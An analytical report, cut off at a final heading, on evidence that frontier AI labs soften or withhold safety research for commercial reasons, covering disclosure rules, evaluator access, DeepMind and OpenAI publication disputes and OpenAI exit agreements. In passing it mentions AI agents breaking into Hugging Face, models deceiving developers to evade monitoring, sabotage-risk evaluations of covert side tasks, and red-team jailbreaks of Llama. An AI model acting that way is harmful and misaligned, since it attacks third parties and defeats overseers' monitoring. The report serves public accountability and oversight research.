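# Evidence on commercial steering of safety research at frontier AI labs

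## What it would mean for a lab to soften or withhold a finding

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They also do much of the research on whether those models are safe. This research covers how AI systems fail, how people misuse them and what harm they do, including effects on society and jobs. Some findings would hurt sales, a launch or the company's reputation if they became public, and the company that sells the product usually decides what outsiders get to read about them.

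Commercial steering means changing, delaying, blocking or discouraging research because of its effect on the business. Suspicion of it has grown since 2023, with reports that Google DeepMind made its approval of papers stricter, that exit agreements silenced former OpenAI staff, and that departing researchers complained about commercial priorities. Dismissals, late incident reports and disputes over outside evaluations followed in 2026. These episodes vary widely in strength as evidence of steering. A researcher who resigns in protest may know of a suppressed result or may simply dislike the product plans, and a redacted passage may hide an embarrassing figure or details of how a model was trained.

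### The path of a finding

Suppose a team tests a model shortly before launch and finds that it helps with cyberattacks more often than expected. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, staff compile such results into an internal Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study. It also recommends safeguards, but it cannot block a launch. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the panel's members, makes every final decision, may accept any remaining risk and may act without the panel. The board can reverse the decision. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's advice, subject to limits for highly sensitive material, so a fair number of them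 could learn of a result that gets this far.

Those rules date from April 2025 and are changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review at each stage from training to release. The advisory group "may" review the resulting determinations, and a board committee may oversee them.

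Before researchers can publish a finding as a paper, it has to pass publication review, an internal process in which the lab's own managers decide whether to approve its release. The rules differ between companies, and Google DeepMind has reportedly tightened its rules.

The finding may also appear in a system card (or model card), the document a lab publishes with a model to report its safety tests. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy for major launches, but it reserves the right to summarise this information or redact it (remove passages before publication). California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made part of this practice a legal duty. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and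 their results by the time it launches a new frontier model, and it can do so in a system card. The duty covers only foreseeable risks that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, through routes such as weapons assistance or an unsupervised cyberattack. It would not cover a study showing that a chatbot makes its users more dependent on it, or most research on jobs.

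If a model does harm in use or during testing, the developer may publish the finding as an incident report, a public account of what the model did that was harmful or unauthorised. The Californian law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. But those reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, although a separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring outside a test and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk. The office must begin publishing yearly anonymised reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark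 AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Companies can still largely choose whether to publish a full account that names them.

Findings can also become public in two ways that bypass the lab's own publishing process. One is through outside evaluators, who see some of the same evidence and can write about it on terms they negotiate with the lab. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, but they must accept certain redactions, which they may question publicly. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has the highest tier, with six evaluators working inside the lab with access to its internal systems.

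The remaining route is through former staff, who decide for themselves whether to speak, subject to any confidentiality terms they have signed and the consequences those terms impose. The Californian law forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list journalists among those recipients.

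### Five outcomes

Suppose the team in the example found that the model gave working help in 30 of 100 attempts (an invented figure). The lab may publish the finding as it stands, with that figure in the system card. It may soften the finding by changing the wording, numbers or scope so that it does less damage. For example, the lab might write that the model "sometimes" helped, or report only the results for the safeguards that are easiest to defend. It may delay the finding, so that the paper comes out some months after the launch. Or it may withhold the finding, keeping completed work from the public for good or until it no longer matters. A delay therefore becomes withholding if it lasts until the finding no longer matters, which may happen soon if the lab replaces the product within the year.

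The fifth outcome is that the people in charge know of the finding but overrule it and ship the product anyway. This is separate from publication, since a lab can publish the 30 in full and launch on the same day. OpenAI's rules expressly allow its leadership to accept remaining risk. Staff complaints often concern such decisions, and they may be well founded even if no result was withheld. A lab can also overrule a finding and then leave it out of the card. If a study was never allowed to begin, there is no finding to withhold, even if the reason for blocking it was commercial.

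Softening is the hardest of these to detect, because showing it requires two versions of the text. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on the attack in which agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and the two organisations edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting and editing. Without the earlier draft, an outsider cannot tell whether the changes in emphasis and tone made the report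 fairer or merely gentler, and the evaluators' own account gives no example of a finding that changed.

### Other reasons for silence

Labs have reasons to withhold material other than hiding a defect. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic named two: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. For example, a precise account of how testers got a model to assist an attack would also show others how to do it. Labs may also withhold material for privacy or legal reasons. Even METR's embedded team gets no customer data or legally privileged documents, and lawyers may be advising a lab that has just had an incident to say little. The Californian law allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer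 must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original text for five years.

Trade secrets are the hardest case to classify, because protecting one is itself a commercial motive. A lab may withhold information because rivals could learn how its product works or because customers could learn how it fails. Only the second reason makes it the kind of steering that matters here, but a single paragraph can reveal both. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

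METR has twice reviewed redactions of this sort with access to the unredacted text. Both times, the redactions were in Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own undermines work or safeguards in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR considered the scope of the cuts, the stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and materiality, which is whether a cut passage bore on any point where METR disagreed with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the cuts justified on balance. They were relatively small and covered details such as the filtering of training data and the differences between model generations. METR asked Anthropic to summarise one group of redacted details, on how the company had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models,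 and the final version said more about them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR wrote that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though "commercially sensitive" described it accurately. METR still judged that none of the five redacted passages would have significantly improved public understanding of the risk.

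This is decent evidence that those redactions hid nothing scandalous, but it covers only what Anthropic first wrote down and then cut. The company also told METR things privately that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether each omission was appropriate. One was that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability, so omitting this left the model looking somewhat more dangerous than it was.

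Weak science is the most ordinary explanation for a softened or withheld finding. Drafts change because reviewers find mistakes in them. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report; the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its text in response. Someone who saw only the first and last drafts of such a report would see that claims had disappeared and numbers had changed, and could easily mistake the corrections for softening. A manager who holds back a paper because its sample is too small may be right, or may be applying a stricter standard to unfavourable results than to favourable ones. To find out, one would need to compare how the lab treats favourable results of similar quality.

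### What a proven case needs

Proving that a lab softened or withheld a finding for business reasons requires identifying the finding, showing that someone changed it or held it back, and showing that the reason was commercial. Accounts often do only one or two of these and leave readers to assume the rest.

A US government study shows why the motive for withholding a finding needs its own evidence. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the organisation Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways round the safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages, including Russian and Gujarati. The completed report was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability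 study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter, who said the purpose was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The finding about Llama was unfavourable to a frontier lab, but the government withheld it, reportedly for political reasons.

Resignations tend to fail an earlier test, that of identifying a finding. When Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, she criticised the prospect of advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic the same month, wrote about how hard it is to make values govern actions. Both spoke under their own names about companies where they had worked. The passages quoted in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* do not mention a result that either company held back.

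How well an account supports any part of the proof depends on its source. Internal documents are the strongest evidence because they record what people wrote before there was a public dispute to win, although a leaked page may lack context. Named first-hand testimony comes next. The witness was there and has a reputation to lose, but may be biased by a grievance or a new employer. Accounts from several anonymous sources are weaker, because readers can't check who the sources are, even if a reporter can, and the sources may all be repeating the same meeting. Inference from timing or incentives is the weakest. It can show that a company had a motive, but companies nearly always have a motive to soften or withhold unfavourable findings.

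The Reuters article on evaluators contains all four grades of evidence. Its reporters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Executives and experts spoke on the record. Two unnamed people said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish; Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence inferred that evaluators' dependence on access gives the labs leverage. The evidence for the contract clause is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the labs sought strict control over publication.

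Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an account by the news outlet Axios that drew on more than two dozen people, some of whom feared that executives would put commercial interests above safety. This is good evidence of worry inside the labs, but the number of sources does not make it evidence that a lab softened or withheld a finding. The fear concerns what executives might do, and the account includes no withheld result that anyone could check.

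### How much an episode should change one's mind

Most episodes will fall short of proof but still count as evidence. An episode's weight depends on how much more likely it would be if labs routinely withheld unfavourable findings than if they did not. This is the likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the prior odds that labs routinely withhold such findings by this ratio gives the updated odds. The following example uses invented numbers and starts from even odds, 1 to 1.

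| Episode (invented numbers) | Chance if findings are routinely withheld | Chance if they are not | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher resigns and criticises the lab's priorities | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Several anonymous sources describe a result cut before a launch | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 to 1 |
| A document shows a named result cut to protect a launch | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 to 1 |

The resignation is the most likely episode in the table and the least informative. Labs employ many people who worry about AI, and some of them will leave angry even if their company publishes everything. The document is rare in either case, but it is very hard to explain in an honest lab. Its second probability, for a lab that does not routinely withhold findings, is 0.02 rather than zero because a single manager may still withhold one. A proven case of withholding is therefore only partial evidence of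 a routine. A sceptic whose odds for routine withholding started at 1 to 4 would reach 3.75 to 1 after seeing the document, but only 0.375 to 1 after the resignation alone.

The ratios of several episodes can be multiplied together only if the episodes are independent of one another, given the state of affairs at the lab. Three unconnected resignations would move even odds to about 3.4 to 1, but if three colleagues leave over the same product decision, the second and third resignations add little evidence to the first.

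The same calculation applies when no incriminating document appears. On these invented figures, the probability of finding none is 0.7 if withholding is routine and 0.98 if it is not, so finding none lowers even odds that withholding is routine only to about 0.7 to 1. Labs keep their own files, so a clean public record is roughly what one would expect either way.

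## How papers are approved at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google invented and published much of the technology behind today's chatbots. In 2017 eight of its researchers described the Transformer, a design that lets AI models process large amounts of data efficiently, and by 2019 Google was using it in its search engine. OpenAI built its GPT models on the same design. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that ChatGPT's success surprised Google, which declared a "code red" and reorganised.

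The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told his staff in February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. The Post cited people with knowledge of the meeting. Google had merged its Brain research team with DeepMind that April. Former employees told Sifted that it was still unclear what the merger would mean for researchers whose work was far from any product.

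The aim was to stop rivals from profiting from Google's inventions, which is different from hiding defects. But a rule that ties publication to products suits some research badly. Unlike a new training method, a study of how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice cannot become a product, so the rule doesn't make clear when researchers may publish it.

### The Financial Times report on DeepMind

The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report of 1 April 2025 in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists said that stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) now had to wait six months if the company considered them "strategic". Researchers also needed several approvals for a paper, according to Investing.com's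 summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Gemini, Google's main AI model, compared with rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. Another source said that being unable to publish was a "career killer" for a researcher, and some staff left directly because of the restrictions, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

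The most serious allegation came from one current employee, who told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped the publication of work showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like hostile tit-for-tat. *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the article on joshuaberkowitz.us, repeats both claims. Some retellings make the sourcing look broader than it was. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, for example, attributes both claims to "researchers". The Financial Times had seven sources for the general tightening of approvals, three for the reluctance to publish results that reflect badly on Gemini, and one for the two blocked papers.

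DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. An unnamed person close to the company gave the Financial Times a fuller defence. The person said that DeepMind does not block papers on security vulnerabilities but publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before it is made public. The person added that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the new rules helped researchers who had grown frustrated with spending time on work that would then fail approval for strategic or competitive reasons. In saying this, the person conceded that some papers do fail for those reasons.

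The claim about disclosure has some support. In November 2023, researchers from DeepMind and several universities published an attack that made ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, after giving OpenAI 90 days' notice. So DeepMind did not refuse every paper on ChatGPT's flaws. It may still have refused a later one, or an author may have mistaken a long disclosure delay for a refusal.

### Competitive secrets and unfavourable findings

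Much of what the scientists described concerns competitive secrets. Suppose a DeepMind team finds a cheaper way to train a large model. The embargo gives Google six months to use the method before anyone else can. That delay hurts other scientists, but it doesn't mislead anyone about how safe Gemini is. Demis Hassabis, who then ran the lab, acknowledged this sort of secrecy in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", and called this a shame but understandable.

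Keeping the comparison of Gemini with GPT-4 secret is harder to justify. Knowing that Gemini gives unsafe answers more often than GPT-4 would not help a rival build a better model, though it might well help a customer choose between them. If the employee's account is right, DeepMind withheld an unfavourable finding. Whether it was also a safety finding depends on whether the paper mainly showed that Gemini was less safe or that it was less capable. A paper showing that Gemini was worse at mathematics, for example, would embarrass Google without revealing a danger.

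As described, the embargo could also delay safety findings if managers classed them as strategic. Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 the following March. A team that finished a study of Gemini 2.0's failures in January 2025 and then waited six months would have published in July, and Google could have replied that it had since released a newer model. The Financial Times' sources did not describe such a case.

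The ChatGPT paper would have embarrassed a rival, so a company that suppressed only bad news about itself would have welcomed its publication. If Google did block it, that suggests a wider dislike of hostile publicity. The motive could still be commercial. If each lab spares its competitors in the hope that they will do the same, some of the people best able to find flaws in ChatGPT and Gemini will keep quiet about them, to the detriment of both products' users. But because the paper was not about Google's own product, blocking it would be poor evidence on whether Google hides defects in Gemini.

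The evidence about the Gemini paper is incomplete on all three parts of the test (finding, interference and commercial motive). The finding is identified only in outline, with no title, author, date or figure. The evidence that DeepMind stopped the paper comes from one anonymous employee. Three former scientists described a general reluctance, which makes a commercial motive plausible for this paper but does not establish it. A reviewer might have objected that the paper compared an early version of Gemini with a finished version of GPT-4, which would be a fair reason to send it back. The allegation is specific and credible, but nobody outside the company can check it without a draft showing the reviewers' comments, which would settle most of these questions.

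### Carlini's complaint about security papers

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, made a related complaint under his own name four weeks before the Financial Times article. He was leaving DeepMind after seven years at Google, and *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) is a shortened version of the document he sent to his colleagues. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the previous several years, and that he had been able to publish his own only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the lab's leadership for this and praised his colleagues and direct managers.

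Carlini set out two beliefs that he said the leadership did not share. He thinks research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in limited time. He also thinks papers should be written for scientists, without "the puff of a PR release" or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". The second belief comes close to a complaint about softened papers, but Carlini does not say that a reviewer watered down any particular paper of his.

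Carlini had given his colleagues a longer account, with suggestions for improving the process, but saw no "compelling public interest" in publishing the details of his internal complaints. His statement therefore fails the first part of the three-part test, because he identifies no finding that DeepMind changed or held back. It is good evidence that the approval process hindered security research, but only weak evidence of a commercial motive. PR and legal caution are both business concerns, yet Carlini does not claim that managers were protecting sales.

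There are good reasons to trust his account. He was there, he used his own name, and his audience included colleagues who could contradict him. However, he was about to join Anthropic, a competitor that benefits if researchers see DeepMind as a bad place to publish. I doubt this matters much, because someone trying to damage DeepMind would probably not have withheld the details.

He also called the obstruction "mildly annoying", although this seems inconsistent with his statement that he could no longer do his most important work effectively.

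Carlini's steady output of papers also makes the rules look milder than they may have been. He acknowledged that he was well known and could easily find another job. A junior researcher who needed a promotion might have given up on a paper that Carlini would have pushed through, and outsiders would never have heard of it. His statement also can't be treated as independent of the Financial Times report, because the newspaper's anonymous sources could include Carlini or people who worked closely with him.

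Carlini also wrote that, as he understood it, Anthropic keeps its work on training models and designing products private but publishes safety research, because it does not think safety should be a competitive advantage. Under this rule, publication depends on a paper's subject, so in principle a safety paper that embarrasses the company gets the same treatment as one that flatters it. But Carlini had not yet started work there. He was relying on more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, and he admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. His account shows what Anthropic promised a prominent recruit, but it is weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary employee writes a paper that makes Claude look bad.

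### DeepMind since the new rules

In August 2026 Nolan reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and the firm's researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

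This is a weak inference from timing. The two ratios are three years apart, so they do not show whether the decline sped up when DeepMind tightened its rules. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations for the recent departures, none of which depends on papers having been blocked: cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products.

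People at leading labs told Albergotti that researchers change employers so quickly that the labs might as well publish their work. If they are right, a six-month embargo protects a technique less than it seems to, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. Hassabis disagrees, and thinks the decline in open research has slowed the field. He has since handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, and Dean has left Google, both in August 2026. The new leadership may not keep the rules that Carlini and the Financial Times described.

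### Toner's paper and Brundage's departure

An early dispute at OpenAI concerned a paper that the company had no power to approve. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she worked. The paper examined how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. It contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot with the rush that followed ChatGPT's release.

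In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about the paper in an email to colleagues. He thought it criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

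Anyone can read the paper, and the reported email gives an unusually direct account of the motive. But the case fails the middle part of the test because nobody changed or withheld anything; the paper came out before Altman complained. An OpenAI employee who heard about the reprimand might well have become more careful about the next draft. However, a director has duties to a company that an outside academic does not, and Altman might have objected to the same criticism in an interview. Toner left the board that November, after she and other directors had tried to remove Altman, so her departure cannot be attributed to the paper.

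Miles Brundage worked under OpenAI's publication rules and had helped to write them. He led its policy research and its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote in a post that OpenAI had become so prominent, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes the passage. Brundage also called some limits on publishing in industry reasonable, but said they had become too much for him.

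He gives strong evidence that those limits existed. But he complained about topics and named no finding, so his account does not get past the first part of the test. His explanation is also ambiguous. It could mean that several departments vetted each paper, or that journalists and politicians scrutinized whatever OpenAI released. Either would have given managers reason to worry about the company's reputation and to check the work more carefully.

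### OpenAI's economists

Brundage's departure affected OpenAI's research on jobs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding AGI Readiness and moving its staff to other teams. The group's economists went to work under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, whom OpenAI (2024) had named its first chief economist that week.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that, according to WIRED's four anonymous sources, frustration over this contributed to at least two departures from the team. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and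 serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore uses the harsher phrase "propaganda arm".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal Slack message that WIRED saw. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but argued that because the company also puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes", and it should build solutions as well as publish research. The message could be read in two ways. If the economists found, for example, that firms using ChatGPT hire fewer junior accountants, Kwon might have wanted OpenAI to publish the result together with a plan for retraining, which would be harmless. He might also have wanted the result to wait until someone had a plan, and for lost jobs there may never be a good one. The message is the closest thing to an internal document in the OpenAI case, but Kwon does not tell anyone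 in it to hold a paper back.

The team's place in the company gives some reason for suspicion. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control under President Clinton. Lehane deals with governments, so he has an interest in what they read about jobs. Chatterji told Nextgov (*OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers*, 2025) that the team's paper on how people use ChatGPT could be useful to elected officials and government staff. This reporting line would have made it easy for Lehane's department to influence the research, but it isn't evidence that the department did so.

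OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covered possible disruption as well as benefits. His reply does not contradict the sources' allegations, since a growing team can still be selective about what it releases.

In these accounts, neither WIRED's sources nor Cunningham identified a particular study that OpenAI had blocked or changed. The sources said that the company had grown cautious about work on lost jobs and liked to publicise good news, such as an estimate that its tools save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. An economist who had previously worked with OpenAI said, also anonymously, that it increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. This case has more witnesses than the one about Gemini and GPT-4, but no specific finding has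 been identified. On the second and third parts of the test, the witnesses describe only a general attitude, so the complaint deserves to be taken seriously but is not proven.

The sources could be right even if OpenAI never stopped a finished paper, because a manager who wants good news can choose which studies to begin. A team might publish accurate figures on how many minutes ChatGPT saves office workers and never study whether employers then hire fewer of them. Cunningham's complaint about advocacy would fit this kind of steering at least as well as it fits withholding finished papers. He had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, and he now works for METR.

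### What the economists have published since

In April 2026 OpenAI released *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study of the subject it had allegedly become reluctant to discuss. OpenAI observes that exposure, the extent to which AI can do a job's tasks, does not show whether the job will disappear. For each occupation, the framework therefore also asks whether a person remains central to delivering the work, supervising it or taking responsibility for it, and whether customers would buy so much more of a cheaper service that employment holds up. OpenAI applied these questions to 921 occupations, which cover about 148 million American jobs.

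The shares and examples below come from Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). Each job count is the share multiplied by the total.

| Group | Share of jobs | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest near-term risk of automation | 18% | 27 million | Customer service |
| Employment could shrink, though people still lead the work | 24% | 36 million | HR specialists |
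| Employment could grow because of AI | 12% | 18 million | Software developers |
| Least immediate change | 46% | 68 million | Teachers |

These results suggest that OpenAI does not completely ban publishing bad news about jobs. It put its name to a study that places 42% of American jobs, about 62 million, in groups where AI could automate the work or reduce employment. The economists warned that these groups are not forecasts of job losses. They also reported that unemployment had so far risen less among workers in the highest-risk group than among those facing the least immediate change.

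The study was nevertheless good publicity. Morningstar presented it as a rebuttal of gloomier forecasts, with "just 18%" of jobs at relatively higher risk. It reported that even within that group, the economists thought reorganisation or expansion more likely than job losses. Chatterji makes a similar case in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*, arguing that AI does not necessarily replace a worker just because it can do one of the worker's tasks. That is a respectable economic argument, and looking beyond exposure is sound method, but it is also what an advocacy arm would want to say. Only earlier drafts, or a list of the studies the team considered and dropped, would show whether anyone had shaped the conclusions to suit the company.

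It is unclear which findings about jobs would hurt an AI company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of office work. eWeek notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. A forecast of mass automation may also impress customers who hope to cut costs. OpenAI could therefore have commercial reasons to downplay job losses to politicians while emphasizing its models' abilities to buyers.

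The team has also widened its stated agenda. In the newsletter post *The "How" and "Why"*, one of its members lists questions about the distribution of economic power and about AI systems that improve themselves, and concedes that a small team inside an AI lab cannot be the only source of truth. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened an Economic Research Exchange that lets outside researchers use its tools and data to study how AI affects workers and firms. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first cohort, by 19 researchers from institutions such as the University of Chicago, HEC Paris and Columbia.

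University economists have careers outside OpenAI, so they risk less by disappointing it than its own staff do. But the company still chooses the projects, partly by their fit with its priorities, and controls the data. In its announcement, OpenAI promises "credible, independent evidence" and mentions "review processes", but does not explain what the reviewers may change. A review that only protects users' privacy would leave an economist free to report that ChatGPT had put people out of work. If OpenAI can also object to conclusions, or refuse data for a follow-up study after an unwelcome result, the outside researchers will face some of the pressure that Cunningham described.

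## OpenAI's exit agreements and the silence of former staff

Brundage and Cunningham both left OpenAI after it had stopped asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. People who left before May 2024 risked losing earnings if they refused to make that promise or later broke it. The news site Vox published the exit documents that month. These documents are firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts of blocked papers, but they concern all criticism of OpenAI, not research in particular.

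### What a departing employee signed

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which are shares in the profits of a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of an employee's units vested (became the employee's own) on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. A hypothetical employee with units worth $4 million who resigned after two and a half years would have vested 62.5% of them (25% plus half of the remaining 75%), worth $2.5 million. According to Vox, employees tend to regard vested equity much like salary they have already received.

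Within 60 days of leaving OpenAI, a former employee had to sign a general release, which gives up legal claims against the company. Otherwise she lost all her units, including the vested ones, and had to return any payments she had received on them since leaving. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave OpenAI room to add other promises. A recruit who read these terms closely would have learned that she might have to give up her right to sue, but not that she would also have to promise not to criticise the company.

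The employee would find that out when she resigned. OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day condition in its exit letter and set out the promises in a document headed "General Release". For signing, she kept her vested units and received nothing else. She gave up many kinds of legal claims, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing.

She also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This nondisparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. A former researcher who accurately described a model's failure in a safety test might have breached it, although she could have argued that she meant to inform people rather than harm the company.

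Another clause required her to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them talked. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The clause's wording covers only the terms and the amount of the settlement, but a signatory could hardly have explained her silence without revealing one of the terms.

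If OpenAI proved that former staff who signed had breached the agreement, it could still take back their equity and claim damages and legal costs. Most disputes would go to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

The release also lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven days, even though the exit letter allowed 60. Vox reviewed two cases with this deadline. In one, OpenAI refused the employee's request for another week to study the documents. In the other, the employee asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

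### OpenAI's control over selling the equity

The holding company's agreement gave OpenAI other ways to put pressure on former staff. OpenAI could remove a member if it decided in good faith that keeping that person would be materially adverse to its interests, and then cancel the person's units at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could plausibly call damaging criticism materially adverse. Vox describes this power to remove members and cancel their units as applying to any employee the company had dismissed. The agreement's wording is narrower in one respect, because OpenAI first needs one of several listed grounds, but it also covers people who were not dismissed.

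OpenAI also controlled sales of its units. They did not trade on a stock exchange, and holders could not transfer them without the company's consent. In practice, holders had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff and former staff sell to chosen buyers. The manager of the holding company, itself an OpenAI entity, set the time and price and decided who could take part.

One former employee refused to sign the first version of the release and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then warned him in new documents that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might have had no way to sell them. When Vox asked about this, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That reply covers people who join competitors but does not address what would happen to someone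 who refused to sign.

### What Altman and his colleagues knew

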